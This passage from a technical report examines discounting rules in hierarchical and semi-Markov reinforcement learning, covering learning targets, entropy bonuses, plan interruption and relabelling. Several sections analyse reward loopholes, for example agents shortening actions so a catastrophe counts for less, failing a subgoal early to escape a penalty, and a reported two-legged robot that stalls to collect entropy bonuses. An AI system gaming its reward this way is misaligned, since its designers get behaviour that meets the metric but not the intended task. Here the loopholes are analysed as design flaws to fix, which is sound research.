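These early models already covered decisions that change how long things last. In one of Howard's examples, which has no discounting, a factory can pay for better maintenance that raises a machine's average running time from 0.2 to 0.5 time units. It can also hire an outside crew that cuts the average repair time from 0.25 to about 0.14. Taking both options doubles average profit per unit of time from 1 to 2, even though each costs more per unit of time while in use.

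*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems* (Bradtke and Duff, 1994) extended the rule to agents that learn from experience. After a transition that takes τ time units, its algorithms multiply the estimated value of the next state by e^(−βτ), where β is the discount rate. Bradtke and Duff tested one of them on a simulated system that sends each arriving customer to one of two queues. The controller had to decide whenever a customer arrived, so it could not gain by shortening its actions. Sutton and colleagues then applied the rule to options, where the agent's own choices determine how long an action lasts.

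Bortkiewicz and colleagues say that layered controllers usually discount per action instead, but they cite only the HiTS paper, where the evidence is mixed. In that paper, Gürtler and colleagues describe the upper level's task as a semi-Markov decision process and discount rewards inside each action, which is half of the older rule. An earlier paper, *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018), is a clearer example of a design without the older rule. Its method adds up the rewards from a fixed number of steps without discounting them and passes the total to a standard learning algorithm. The exponent may have disappeared from some designs because it made no difference to the weights between actions until upper levels began to choose how long their actions lasted.

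A method can discount by elapsed time even when its equations show no explicit duration. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues mostly use the notation of ordinary Markov decision processes, partly because the semi-Markov form assumes that each option runs to its end. But their model of an option gives the discounted probability of stopping in each state, averaged over all possible durations. That probability already includes the discount for elapsed time, so the equation doesn't need a separate γ^d. To tell whether a particular controller discounts by decisions or by elapsed time, one has to check how it computes its learning targets.

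The exponent was already sixty years old when Bortkiewicz and colleagues proposed it in 2022. They added an account of what can go wrong without it when a policy controls how long its actions last, and a requirement to use it at every level of a layered controller.

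## Why is a separate discount for each event harder to learn with?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues warn that event-specific discounting may cause "technical issues" for existing algorithms, but they don't list them. Most learning programs are written for one fixed γ, so part of the work is bookkeeping. The harder problems come from bonuses that some algorithms add for every decision, and from measuring time in small ticks, which makes good and bad actions difficult to tell apart.

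### Changing the learning target

Many agents learn off-policy, which means they can learn from experience gathered under earlier versions of their policy. The agent stores this experience in a replay buffer. Each record normally holds the state in which an action began, the action, the reward R and the next state s′. To learn from a record, the agent moves its estimate of the action's value towards the learning target R + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

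With event-specific discounting, the program has to do three things differently:

1. It stores the action's duration d in the record, since the two states alone don't show how much time passed between them.
2. While the action runs, it adds up the rewards, discounted by the time since the action began, to get R.
3. It replaces the target with R + γ^d V(s′).

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* calls the corresponding change to the Bellman equation "straightforward". Suppose the ship in the Drawbridge task loses 1 point per instance and γ is 0.999. The agent can choose an action that lasts 5 instances or one that lasts 100, and both end in states with an estimated value of −200. The agent currently estimates the value of each action at −250, and each update moves that estimate a tenth of the way to its target.

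| | Action of 5 instances | Action of 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the action, R | −4.99 | −95.21 |
| Discount, γ^d | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Discounted value of the next state | −199.00 | −180.96 |
| Learning target | −203.99 | −276.17 |
| New estimate | −245.40 | −252.62 |

If the programmer forgot the exponent and multiplied by 0.999 in both cases, the target would be too low by only 0.8 points for the short action but by 18.8 for the long one. The agent would then learn to avoid long actions more than it should.

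When an agent chooses how long its actions last, it changes its own discount, and the usual formula for improving a policy doesn't cover that case. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (Karimi, Jin and colleagues, 2022) derives a new formula to adapt Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, for an agent that chooses both a movement and its duration. The program estimates how an action's value would change if the action lasted slightly longer, and adjusts the policy's durations accordingly. The value estimate therefore needs the duration as an input.

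### Targets that span several actions

Some algorithms wait for the rewards of several actions before they use an estimated value. Each reward then needs a discount for all the time that came before it. For the ship's three actions of 5, 3 and 4 instances, the target is

R₁ + γ⁵R₂ + γ⁸R₃ + γ¹²V(s′).

*Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) gives the general formula, in which each exponent is the sum of the durations so far. A program that counts actions instead would use the exponents 1, 2 and 3.

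Other algorithms estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. A common method is generalized advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts from the prediction error δ, the difference between the learning target and the current value estimate, and adds the errors from later decisions with shrinking weights. In the original version, each further decision multiplies the weight by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. With varying durations, the estimate A for a decision becomes

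A = δ + γ^d λ A′,

where A′ is the estimate for the next decision and δ also uses γ^d. *Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation with Adaptive Forward Simulation Time* (2021) derived a version of this for a navigating robot, and *MotionPyramid* (2026) uses it for policies that act on a simulator at varying intervals.

These formulas still apply λ once per decision. With λ = 0.95, and before discounting by γ, an error 100 instances later keeps 77% of its weight if five actions lie in between, but only 0.6% if a hundred do. So the durations the agent chooses still affect how it learns from distant events. This doesn't bring back the shortening incentive, because λ isn't part of the return that defines the agent's objective. But if the value estimates are poor, an agent that takes short actions may be slow to connect an early choice with a much later catastrophe.

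*Finding the Time to Think* (2026), which trains agents to choose how long to plan before acting, warns that leaving out the exponent, and so ignoring durations, would bias the agent towards many short planning periods over fewer long ones. This is true when the agent expects losses, because the program then discounts them too little after a long period. When the agent expects gains, the same mistake favours long periods instead.

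### When the program can't see when a reward arrived

To discount rewards within an action, the program must observe each one as it arrives. A robot's hardware may report only a single reward at the end of each interval, along with the new state. In *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out that the standard return gives the first of these rewards its full weight, although it arrives one interval after the decision, and discounts every later reward for one interval too few. They correct this by starting the discounting one interval earlier, so that a reward reported after an action of d instances gets an extra factor of γ^d.

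The correction matters only when intervals differ in length, because with equal intervals it multiplies every return by the same number and doesn't change which action is best. Suppose a penalty of 100 points lies 100 instances ahead, γ is 0.999, and the agent receives the penalty only when the current action ends. Without the correction, the penalty lowers the return by 100 points if one action fills the whole period, by 92.3 if five equal actions do, and by 90.6 if a hundred do. The agent therefore has the same weak incentive to shorten its last action as when the rewards within an action are summed without discounting. With the correction, the penalty lowers the return by 90.5 points in every case.

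The correction assumes the reward occurs at the end of the interval. If the penalty fell at the start of a 100-instance action, the corrected return would discount it by almost 10% too much. De Asis and Sutton say that designers who know when rewards occur should use that time in the exponent instead.

An experiment tested the correction on a simulated servo reaching task. The target interval between decisions was 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with random variation and a 1% chance of a delay of about a second. The corrected and uncorrected versions each ran 100 times for 25 simulated minutes. When both were properly tuned, the corrected version never did worse and sometimes did significantly better, and its advantage grew with the length of the interval. The experiment used a γ of 0.25 per second, which discounts far more heavily than most controllers in this report, so the benefit would usually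 be smaller when γ is closer to 1.

### Small ticks need a γ close to 1

Under time-based discounting, γ has to move closer to 1 as the ticks get shorter. To keep a horizon of 10 seconds, for example, an engineer has to raise γ from 0.99 at ten ticks per second to about 0.999 at a hundred. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give the general rule that γ should equal the discount for one unit of time raised to the power of the tick's length.

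A γ close to 1 makes learning slower when actions are short. By Chen and colleagues' bound, cutting the error in the value estimates a hundredfold can take up to 4,603 rounds of updates if γ is 0.999 and every action lasts one instance. If every action lasts 30 instances, it takes at most 154 rounds, because each update multiplies the next state's error by 0.999³⁰, or about 0.97. With a fixed factor of 0.97 per decision, it takes at most 152 rounds however long the actions last. Decision-step discounting therefore prevents short actions from slowing learning, but it does so by making the agent look less far ahead in time.

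Short actions also make it harder to tell which choice is best. Suppose the state is worth about −200, and the agent loses 2 points for every second it turns the ship the wrong way. If it corrects its course after one action, it loses 2 points when actions last a second, 0.2 when they last a tenth of a second, and 0.02 when they last a hundredth. A neural network with errors of half a point could find the better one-second action, but would often rank the shorter ones wrongly.

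Tallec and colleagues proved that this happens in general. As the tick shrinks, the difference between the value of an action and the value of its state shrinks in proportion, and in continuous time it disappears. They adopted Baird's 1994 proposal to learn the value of the state separately from each action's advantage per unit of time. In the ship example, the advantage would be −2 points per second for any tick length. They also made the learning rate proportional to the tick and made each random variation in the agent's actions last for several ticks, because variations drawn anew at every tick largely cancel out and the agent explores very little.

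Tallec and colleagues compared their method with two standard algorithms, deep Q-learning and DDPG, a related algorithm for continuous actions. As the ticks got shorter, DDPG did worse on a simulated four-legged walker called Ant and a running robot called Half-Cheetah, and its results on a pendulum became more erratic. Their method was fairly robust to shorter ticks on the pendulum, Ant and a two-legged walker, but less clearly on Half-Cheetah. They had already adjusted γ to the tick length for the standard algorithms, so a suitable discount wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

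Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) found a related difficulty for agents that learn the whole probability distribution of the return instead of just its average. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, they proved that the distributions for different actions also become indistinguishable as the ticks get shorter, though in random environments this can happen more slowly than it does for the averages. If the ticks become a hundred times shorter, the difference in averages shrinks about a hundredfold, while the distance between the distributions may shrink only tenfold. Dividing by the tick length, as Baird's remedy does, therefore doesn't work for distributions.

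Park and colleagues studied policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly according to the returns it achieves. In random environments that meet their conditions, the variance of the basic form of this adjustment has a lower limit inversely proportional to the length of a tick, so making ticks ten times shorter raises that limit tenfold. Variance-reduction techniques help, but Park and colleagues expect the problem to remain if the amount of data per update stays the same.

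These problems come from making decisions very often, not from the exponent d. An upper level that takes 30-instance actions gives each choice more time to affect the outcome. But if it can choose any duration, it may choose very short actions. Since splitting an action no longer changes the return, the agent has no reason to prefer the long actions that are easier to learn from. Karimi and colleagues therefore subtract a small fixed amount for each decision.

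### The lift experiment

Vaartjes and François-Lavet compared the two discounting rules in *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*. They simulated six lifts serving fifteen floors at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in ticks of 0.1 seconds, using button presses recorded there in June 2023. When a passenger called a lift, the agent chose which lift or lifts to send and made no further decision until the next call. It lost 0.01 points per tick for each waiting or travelling passenger and for each moving lift. It gained 2 points when a passenger boarded and 2 more when the passenger arrived.

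The agents trained for 10 million decisions, and the version that did best in validation then ran 20 times in a separate test environment. The fixed discount per decision gave higher average rewards and shorter waits than discounting by ticks.

Vaartjes and François-Lavet offer two explanations. The time between calls ranged from less than a tick on busy days to several hours at night. Time-based discounting therefore kept almost all of the next state's value after some decisions and almost none after others, which they say made learning unstable. The rewards also happened to suit decision-step discounting. Little happened during the long quiet periods, so the average reward between two calls was roughly the same for short and long gaps, and ignoring the length of the gap did little harm.

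The paper's appendix illustrates the instability. The average gap between decisions was 328 ticks, or about 33 seconds. For an average discount of about 0.95 per decision, the appendix gives a γ of about 0.99999 per tick, but the correct figure is 0.99984. With the correct value, the next state keeps nearly all its weight after a one-tick gap and about 0.4% after an hour. With 0.99999, it keeps about 70% after an hour, so the instability of the targets depends heavily on γ.

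This makes the comparison hard to interpret, because Vaartjes and François-Lavet list only one discount factor, 0.95, and don't report tuning γ separately for each rule. If they used 0.95 per tick, the time-based controller had a horizon of 20 ticks, or 2 seconds, which is too short to plan a lift journey. A γ of 0.99984 would have given it a horizon of about 11 minutes, and 0.99999 nearly 3 hours. Part of the difference in performance may therefore come from the controllers' different horizons rather than from the discounting rule.

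Passengers decided when to press the buttons, so the agent also couldn't choose when its next decision would come. It had no shortening incentive, so there was no exploit for time-based discounting to prevent. The experiment is evidence that time-based discounting can make learning harder when gaps vary widely, but it doesn't test whether the rule is worth the added difficulty for an agent that controls its own durations.

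The detonation-engine study described earlier had the opposite result, in a simpler setting. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers with decision intervals from 0.25 to 8 time units. Training went better when they adjusted γ to give every controller a horizon of 10 time units than when they used the same γ for all. At the shortest interval, this horizon covers 40 decisions, and Holme and colleagues note that having so many makes it harder to identify which one caused a later reward. Each controller kept the same interval throughout training, so it never had to learn from targets with widely different discounts. The lift agent did, which may be why the two studies disagree.

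### Bonuses for each decision

Bortkiewicz and colleagues train their upper levels with Soft Actor-Critic, which gives the agent a bonus after each decision for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps exploring. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. If the program switches to time-based discounting but doesn't change the bonus, the agent can collect more bonuses in the same time by taking shorter actions.

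Suppose the bonus is always b and the process never ends. If every action lasts d instances, the bonuses add up to

b + γ^d b + γ^(2d) b + … = b/(1 − γ^d).

With γ = 0.999, this is 1,000b for one-instance actions but about 34b for 30-instance actions. With a fixed discount of 0.97 per decision, it is about 33b regardless of the action's duration. Switching to time-based discounting therefore removes one incentive to shorten actions but can create another.

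The new incentive leaves the weight of a penalty unchanged. In the earlier example, the penalty 100 instances ahead still lowers the return by 90.5 points, however the agent divides those instances into actions. With a bonus of 0.1 per decision, five 20-instance actions earn about 0.5 points in bonuses and a hundred one-instance actions earn about 9.5. The agent therefore gains about 9 points by shortening its actions, but it would still give up 20 points to prevent the catastrophe if it could make just as many decisions afterward.

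The size and direction of the effect depend on the settings. In Drawbridge, Bortkiewicz and colleagues multiply the entropy by about 0.02 and allow at most five upper-level actions, so the bonuses can total only about 0.1 points per unit of entropy. In their pendulum task, the multiplier is about 2.5 and the limit is 22 actions, so the bonuses can total up to 56 points per unit. Entropy can also be negative when an agent chooses from a continuous range and concentrates on a small part of it. The bonus is then negative, so the agent gains by making fewer decisions. In the robot-arm task, the algorithm steers the upper level's entropy towards about −13, so the effect would probably favour long actions there.

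This argument about durations is a derivation, not an experimental finding. The closest evidence comes from *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022), which studied agents that could collect more bonuses by making an episode last longer. In one task, an agent had to walk along a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 points per step until it reached the end. The bonus was initially about 0.14 per step, so the agent gained by not finishing. When the bonus's multiplier was fixed, the agent made hardly any progress. In another task, a two-legged robot did the splits and stayed where it was, collecting bonuses until time ran out.

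Karimi and colleagues give an entropy bonus for each decision and discount by elapsed time, so their agent could also have this incentive to make decisions more often. They also subtract a penalty for each decision, 0.05 points in simulation and 0.02 on a real robot arm, which counteracts the incentive. The penalty cancels the bonus if it equals the average bonus, but they introduced it because frequent decisions make training harder, and they don't discuss using it to offset the bonus. They also warn that performance can be sensitive to the size of the penalty.

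A designer could instead scale the bonus with an action's duration d, multiplying it by (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). A 30-instance action would then get about 29.6 times the bonus of a one-instance action, and a constant bonus b would total 1,000b however long the actions last. The designer would have to make b much smaller to keep the bonus for a long action from outweighing the task's own rewards.

Yu and colleagues tested two simpler remedies on their own problem. One subtracts the recent average from each bonus, so extra decisions add no bonus on average. The other uses the bonus only when updating the policy, not in the learning targets. This still encourages varied actions but doesn't reward the agent for having more decisions ahead of it. The second version performed as well as the original algorithm or better across a large set of control tasks.

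## What does discounting by elapsed time demand of layered controllers?

Discounting by elapsed time works in a layered controller only if the training program tracks time correctly. Each upper-level action lasts as long as the lower level spends on it, and the lower level is still learning. The program must also keep the timing correct even if it rewrites old records, cuts actions short, or leaves out what followed a failure.

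### Durations that drift during training

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), the older design that HiTS improved on. The lower level gets at most H attempts to reach each subgoal. H was 10 in simulated robots with three levels of control and usually between 20 and 30 in those with two. The upper level loses 1 point per subgoal until the agent reaches the task's goal. HAC discounts later rewards by one factor of γ for each subgoal, however many attempts it took.

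Early in training the lower level often misses its subgoals, so the upper level would learn from results that soon go out of date. HAC handles this with hindsight relabelling. If the upper level asks a robot arm to reach position A and the arm ends up at B, the program stores a record in which the upper level asked for B. A perfect lower level would have produced the same record, so the record stays useful as the real lower level improves. For the same reason, Levy and colleagues wanted the upper level's reward to depend only on the state reached and the goal, not on the path taken to that state.

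Relabelling corrects for where the lower level ends up but not for when it gets there, so a lower level that gets faster can still upset the upper level's timing. In the five separate training runs that Gürtler and colleagues show on their moving-platform task, HAC sometimes found a solution but usually lost it as the lower level got faster. Allowing the upper level more subgoals per episode helped only slightly, and HAC's success rate stayed at around 50%.

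Time-based discounting would bring this drift into HAC's learning targets. With a factor of 0.97 per decision, a penalty after ten subgoals has a weight of 0.74 however fast the lower level is. With a factor of 0.999 per instance, the weight is 0.82 if each subgoal takes 20 instances and 0.90 if each takes 10. The 0.90 weight is correct once the agent arrives sooner, but the replay buffer would still hold records with the old durations. Anyone who adds the exponent to HAC therefore also needs a way to stop durations from depending on the lower level's current skill.

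### Subgoals with a fixed time

HiTS provides one, because the upper level chooses both a subgoal and a duration, and the lower level stays in control for exactly that long. Relabelling a record replaces the subgoal but keeps the duration. Gürtler and colleagues proved that the relabelled records then fit a single semi-Markov decision process that doesn't change during training. For HAC's kind of relabelling, they proved this only for states and rewards, not for durations. The proof for HiTS assumes that the agent has no influence on the parts of the environment outside its direct control. This is true of a drawbridge that opens on its own schedule, but not of a tennis ball once the racket hits it.

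Gürtler and colleagues define the upper level's reward for each subgoal as R − c. R is the sum of the environment's rewards while the subgoal lasts, discounted by elapsed time as the full time-based rule requires, and c is the fixed penalty for issuing a subgoal.

Their paper doesn't specify the discount from one subgoal to the next. It calls the upper level's task a semi-Markov decision process, which would normally imply γ^d, but the other evidence suggests a single γ. The upper level of HiTS shares its code with their version of HAC, and Levy and colleagues' original HAC uses one γ per subgoal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues cite HiTS as an example of discounting by the number of actions, and they had to modify its learning algorithm to discount by time. The value of γ also fits this reading. If the discount were 0.97 per instance, an event 400 instances ahead would keep about five millionths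 of its weight, so the upper level could hardly plan a voyage in Drawbridge.

The source code would show whether HiTS uses γ^d. According to martius-lab's *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with Timed Subgoals (HiTS)*, the web page that accompanies the paper, the algorithm is in a separate repository called Graph-RL. If that code does use γ^d, HiTS already discounted by elapsed time, and the 2022 comparison between HiTS and its time-based version mostly compared two values of γ.

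### Replacing a plan partway through

HiTS commits the agent to each subgoal until its time is up. If the drawbridge opens early, the ship has to finish waiting before the upper level can respond. Bortkiewicz and colleagues therefore let the upper level reconsider at every time instance, in four steps:

1. The program updates the current action for the time that has passed. "Reach point x in 30 instances" becomes "reach point x in 18 instances" after 12 instances.
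2. The upper level proposes an action for the present state, using the same random element that it used to choose the current action.
3. The program compares the proposal with the current action.
4. If the proposal is sufficiently better or different, the program ends the current action at that level and every level below, stores what happened as training records, and has those levels choose again with new random elements.

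The second step matters because the policy is partly random, to allow exploration. If the random element changed each time, the proposal could differ from the current action even though nothing in the environment had changed, and the program might keep interrupting for no reason. In controllers with more than two levels, the program checks the top level first, because a new plan there makes the plans below it obsolete.

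Bortkiewicz and colleagues offer two versions of the comparison. One uses the upper level's value estimates and interrupts when

Q(s, proposal) − Q(s, current) > αδ,

where δ is a running estimate of how much the values of newly started actions vary, measured as a standard deviation. They set α to 0.5. If δ is 20, the proposal has to be more than 10 points better. A current plan worth −210 would survive a proposal worth −203 but not one worth −195.

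The other version ignores values and compares the movements that the two actions call for. The program divides the distance and direction to each target by the time allowed, which gives an average velocity: v for the current action and v′ for the proposal. It interrupts when

‖v′ − v‖ > α · ½(‖v′‖ + ‖v‖),

where ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. They set α to 1. If both targets lie in the same direction, one plan must then be more than three times as fast as the other to trigger an interruption. If the speeds are equal, the directions must differ by more than 60 degrees. At α = 2 the program would never interrupt, because the difference between two velocities can't exceed the sum of their lengths.

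### How an interruption changes the discount

Under decision-step discounting, every interruption adds a decision. Three interruptions before a penalty multiply its weight by 0.97³, or 0.913, so the penalty counts for about 9% less even if the ship keeps the same course. Under time-based discounting, interruptions don't change the penalty's weight, because each one only splits the same stretch of time into two actions.

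Decision-step discounting can also reward switching to a worse plan. Suppose the ship is partway through an action, continuing is worth −200 from this point, and the best alternative is worth −203. If the controller adds up rewards within an action without discounting them, continuing contributes −200 to the return from the start of the action, while switching contributes −203 × 0.97, or −196.9. Switching improves the return by about 3 points even though the new plan is 3 points worse. When the values are gains instead of losses, the same discounting can penalize a useful correction. Switching from a plan worth 200 to one worth 203 lowers the contribution to the return from 200 to 196.9.

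The value test would reject the switch from −200 to −203 because it compares the two plans from the present moment and leaves out the extra factor. But the upper level learns from the whole return, which includes that factor, so it could learn to prefer situations with frequent interruptions whenever it expects losses. The movement test gives the upper level a more direct route, since it can trigger an interruption by proposing a very different target. A minimum duration for each action normally limits the number of decisions before a penalty, but it would not if the program could end any action after one instance.

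Time-based discounting avoids this because the present moment has the same weight whether or not the agent switches options. An older result depends on this property. Klissarov and colleagues describe a rule from Sutton and colleagues' 1999 paper, under which the agent drops its current option whenever continuing it is worth less than choosing again. If the options themselves don't change, an agent that follows this rule does at least as well as one that always finishes each option. The guarantee fails if switching changes the weight of everything that follows.

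Bortkiewicz and colleagues call time-based discounting a prerequisite for interruptions. This is an overstatement if they mean that their method could not run without it, since both tests work under either rule. But without it, the agent would gain or lose from an interruption regardless of whether the new plan is better.

However, time-based discounting doesn't keep actions long. Klissarov and colleagues warn that when an agent is still learning its options, unrestricted interruption can lead it to stop every option after a single step, which leaves no hierarchy. The thresholds in the two tests make this less likely, because small differences between plans don't trigger an interruption. Frequent checks also take more computing time, because the 2022 method runs its upper level at every instance, while a controller that finishes each action runs it only between actions.

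### Recording what actually happened

Once a program can interrupt actions, it must discount by the time each action actually took. Using the planned time would be worse than applying the same discount to every decision regardless of duration. An agent could plan actions of 100 instances and interrupt each one after a single instance. Over the 100 instances before a catastrophe, the planned durations would add up to 10,000. At γ = 0.999 per instance, a penalty of 100 points would then count as less than 0.01 points. With a fixed discount of 0.97 per decision, it would count as 4.8 points after the same 100 actions.

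Even without interruptions, the planned and actual times can differ slightly. In HiTS, the upper level outputs a time that can be fractional. The program subtracts 1 from it at every instance and requests a new subgoal when the result is zero or less, so a planned time of 4.2 lasts 5 instances. If the program used the planned time in the exponent, the agent could choose times of 0.01, each of which would last a full instance but be discounted as a hundredth of one. A reward of 100 points 100 instances ahead would then count as 99.9 points instead of 90.5. The agent couldn't shrink a penalty this way, because rounding up never makes an action shorter than planned.

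Relabelling should also use the elapsed time. If the upper level planned to reach X in 30 instances and the program stopped it at Y after 12, the relabelled action should be "reach Y in 12 instances", with 12 instances of reward and a discount of γ¹². HiTS can leave the planned duration unchanged because the lower level always uses all of it. If a programmer did the same in a controller that interrupts, the record would pair a 30-instance action with 12 instances of reward. In Drawbridge, where the agent loses 1 point per instance, the upper level would learn to expect a loss of about 12 points from an action that really loses about 30. Bortkiewicz and colleagues describe how HiTS replaces the target in hindsight, but they don't discuss the duration.

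The lower level has its own form of relabelling, in which the program treats a state the agent reached during the episode as though it had been the subgoal. In HiTS, the program also changes the time allowed so that it matches when the agent reached that state.

The lower level of HiTS easily meets the requirement that every level have a reward at every time instance, because its reward is zero until its time runs out. The requirement is harder to reconcile with HAC, where the upper level's reward was meant to be independent of the path. The highest level of the 2022 framework uses the original task's rewards, and a collision on the way to a subgoal is part of the path.

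Old records can then be misleading about danger. Early in training, the lower level might hit a pier on its way to a subgoal, giving the upper level a 100-point penalty. Later it might reach the same subgoal in the same time without hitting anything. Relabelling doesn't help, since the ship reached its subgoal both times and only the penalty is out of date. If the lower level later adopts a more dangerous route, the old records will understate the danger instead. The proof for HiTS doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes the reward depends only on the starting state, the subgoal and the time allowed.

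### Levels that look different distances ahead

HAC uses the same γ at every level, but the levels have different horizons because each counts its own decisions. With three levels and H = 10, if every subgoal takes its maximum time, an event 1,000 instances ahead is 10 decisions away for the top level, 100 for the middle and 1,000 for the bottom. At γ = 0.99, the event's weight is 0.90 at the top, 0.37 in the middle and 0.00004 at the bottom.

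Under time-based discounting, the levels look different distances ahead only if each has its own discount factor, as in the framework of Bortkiewicz and colleagues. They then attach different weights to the same event:

| Instances until the event | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 |

The two levels give nearly the same weight to an event 10 instances away. At 200 instances, a penalty of 100 points counts as about 82 points for the upper level and 13 for the lower. If either level could prevent the event by giving up 20 points now, only the upper level would do so.

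These two factors may be close to the ones Bortkiewicz and colleagues used. They give a discount of 0.999 for the upper level of their time-based controllers and no separate figure for the lower level. Their list of settings shared by all methods gives 0.99 for the upper level, which conflicts with the 0.97 or 0.999 they give for most individual methods. The 0.99 may belong to the lower level.

Often the lower level gives a distant event no weight because its episode ends first. If a subgoal lasts 30 instances and the collision is 200 instances away, the episode ends 170 instances before the impact. In HAC, the lower level's discount drops to zero when it reaches its subgoal, so it has no incentive to arrive slowly enough for the ship to stop. In most of the HiTS tasks, the lower level also observes only the agent's own state. In Drawbridge it doesn't observe the bridge, so it couldn't learn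 to anticipate a collision even if the designer penalised it for one.

The upper level therefore has to prevent distant catastrophes through its choice of subgoals. It can do this to some extent, because a subgoal can specify the ship's speed as well as its position. Raising the lower level's discount factor wouldn't make that level more careful about anything beyond its own subgoal, so the upper level's factor largely determines whether the controller takes precautions in time.

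### Escaping a penalty by failing early

A program that assigns a special discount to failures can also lose track of a penalty. HAC's relabelled records contain only subgoals that the agent reached, so its upper levels need a check against choosing subgoals that are too far away. Levy and colleagues found that without one, the upper levels always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. HAC therefore tests 30% of subgoals by having the lower level follow its policy without random exploration. If the lower level misses a tested subgoal, the upper level gets a penalty of H points and a discount of zero.

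Levy and colleagues chose a discount factor of zero because the state that follows a missed subgoal depends on how good the lower level is at the time. Leaving that state out keeps the records independent of the lower level's progress, but it also removes every later reward and penalty from them, even though the episode continues.

Suppose an agent faces a 100-point penalty 100 instances from now. At γ = 0.999 per instance, carrying on is worth −90.5. With H = 20, if the agent instead chooses an impossible subgoal and the program tests it, the stored result is −20, with nothing counted afterwards. The agent appears to gain 70.5 points by failing, but the ship still hits the bridge. Discounting by elapsed time can't prevent this, because a single discount of zero cancels everything after it, however accurate the other discounts are.

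HAC's own settings mostly closed this loophole. Levy and colleagues limited the upper level's value estimates to between −H and 0, so no future could look worse than a failed test. That limit would be dangerous if the task included a catastrophe, because a penalty of 100 points could never count as more than 20. Gürtler and colleagues removed the lower limit because true values can fall below it. Without it, failing early can give a higher return even if the worst thing ahead is another failed test. At γ = 0.97 per decision, an immediate failure gives a return of −20, while two ordinary subgoals followed by a failure give −20.8.

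Gürtler and colleagues closed the loophole in their versions of HAC and HiTS. A failed test still brings a penalty, but the program also adds the discounted value of the state that follows. In the example, the failure is then worth −20 − 90.5, or −110.5, so failing leaves the agent 20 points worse off. However, the upper level again learns from states that depend on the lower level's current skill, which is a disadvantage. Gürtler and colleagues justify the change by argument and don't report an experiment that isolates it.

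HAC shows that giving each event its own discount is not enough to make an agent account for later penalties; the program must also choose the right discount. HAC's program already stored a separate discount with every record, either γ or zero, so an engineer could store γ^d in the same place. Zero is correct when the process has ended, as when the ship reaches the end of the river. After a failed test the process continues, so the record needs γ^d, the discount for the time that has passed.

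The same question arises when the upper level runs out of subgoals. HiTS normally gives it a limited number per episode and ends the episode when they run out. martius-lab's page warns only that this distorts the training logs on tasks with negative rewards, because an agent that uses up its subgoals quickly can show a high return early in training. But if a program also set the discount to zero when the subgoals ran out, an upper level with five subgoals could end a Drawbridge episode after five instances, before a collision at instance 400 could count. It would gain by choosing short actions, even with every earlier reward discounted by elapsed time. To avoid this, the program can treat running out of subgoals like any other timeout and include the discounted value of the last state. HiTS can also run without a limit on subgoals.

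## Has any agent been seen to shorten its actions for this reason?

So far there is no clear case of an agent shortening its actions to make a penalty count for less. In the closest test, Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared HiTS with a version that discounts by elapsed time, but they built no task around a rare catastrophe and didn't compare how long the actions lasted. In other studies, some agents that choose their own action durations prefer short actions, but there are other explanations for this.

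### The 2022 comparison

Bortkiewicz and colleagues used seven tasks. Five came from the HiTS paper, including Drawbridge, the moving platforms and the robot arm. They made the other two by adding chance events to Drawbridge and the platforms task, where the active platform could freeze at each time step with probability 0.005. Discounting by elapsed time sped up learning in Drawbridge and made little difference in the other six. They conclude that the change has no consistent effect on performance.

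Interruption, which let controllers drop an outdated subgoal, helped more. Controllers with it succeeded almost every time in Drawbridge and beat HiTS in four of the seven tasks, including both randomised ones. They also discounted by elapsed time, but that change alone did little in the randomised tasks, so most of the gain there probably came from interruption.

Interruptions do shorten actions, but their timing suggests that here they were mostly a sensible response to new events. In 500 episodes for each of five trained models, many interruptions in the randomised Drawbridge task came within 100 instances of the bridge starting to open. The bridge needs 63 instances to open far enough for the ship. In the platforms task the interruptions were more spread out, probably because a frozen platform doesn't always require a new plan straight away.

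The comparison of discounting rules gives little evidence about the incentive to shorten actions. In Drawbridge, a collision only delays the ship, and the limit of five upper-level actions left the agent little room to add decisions. The results are also success rates, which wouldn't show whether the agent had changed how long its actions lasted.

Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.999 in Drawbridge could explain the faster learning there. If HiTS applies 0.97 per instance inside each action, the agent loses 31.7 points for a single action of 100 instances and 33.3 for one of 400, so taking 300 instances longer makes almost no difference. At 0.999 it loses 95 and 330 points, which gives it a much clearer signal to hurry.

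The reward scheme changed too. If Bortkiewicz and colleagues followed their rules as written, they also removed HiTS's penalty for each subgoal. That penalty discourages short actions, so removing it could have hidden a shift toward longer ones.

### Agents that choose how long to act

In *Deployable Reinforcement Learning with Variable Control Rate*, Wang and Beltrame (2024) trained an agent that controlled how long its actions lasted and faced a large penalty. The agent, trained with their SEAC algorithm, pushes an object across a small map towards a goal. It chooses both the force and how long to apply it, from 0.01 seconds to 1 second. It gains 100 points at the goal and loses 100 if it hits an obstacle. The discount is 0.99 per decision, whatever the duration. The agent learned to begin with one or two long pushes and then make shorter corrections. It needed about 25% fewer decisions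 than a standard agent that made five per second.

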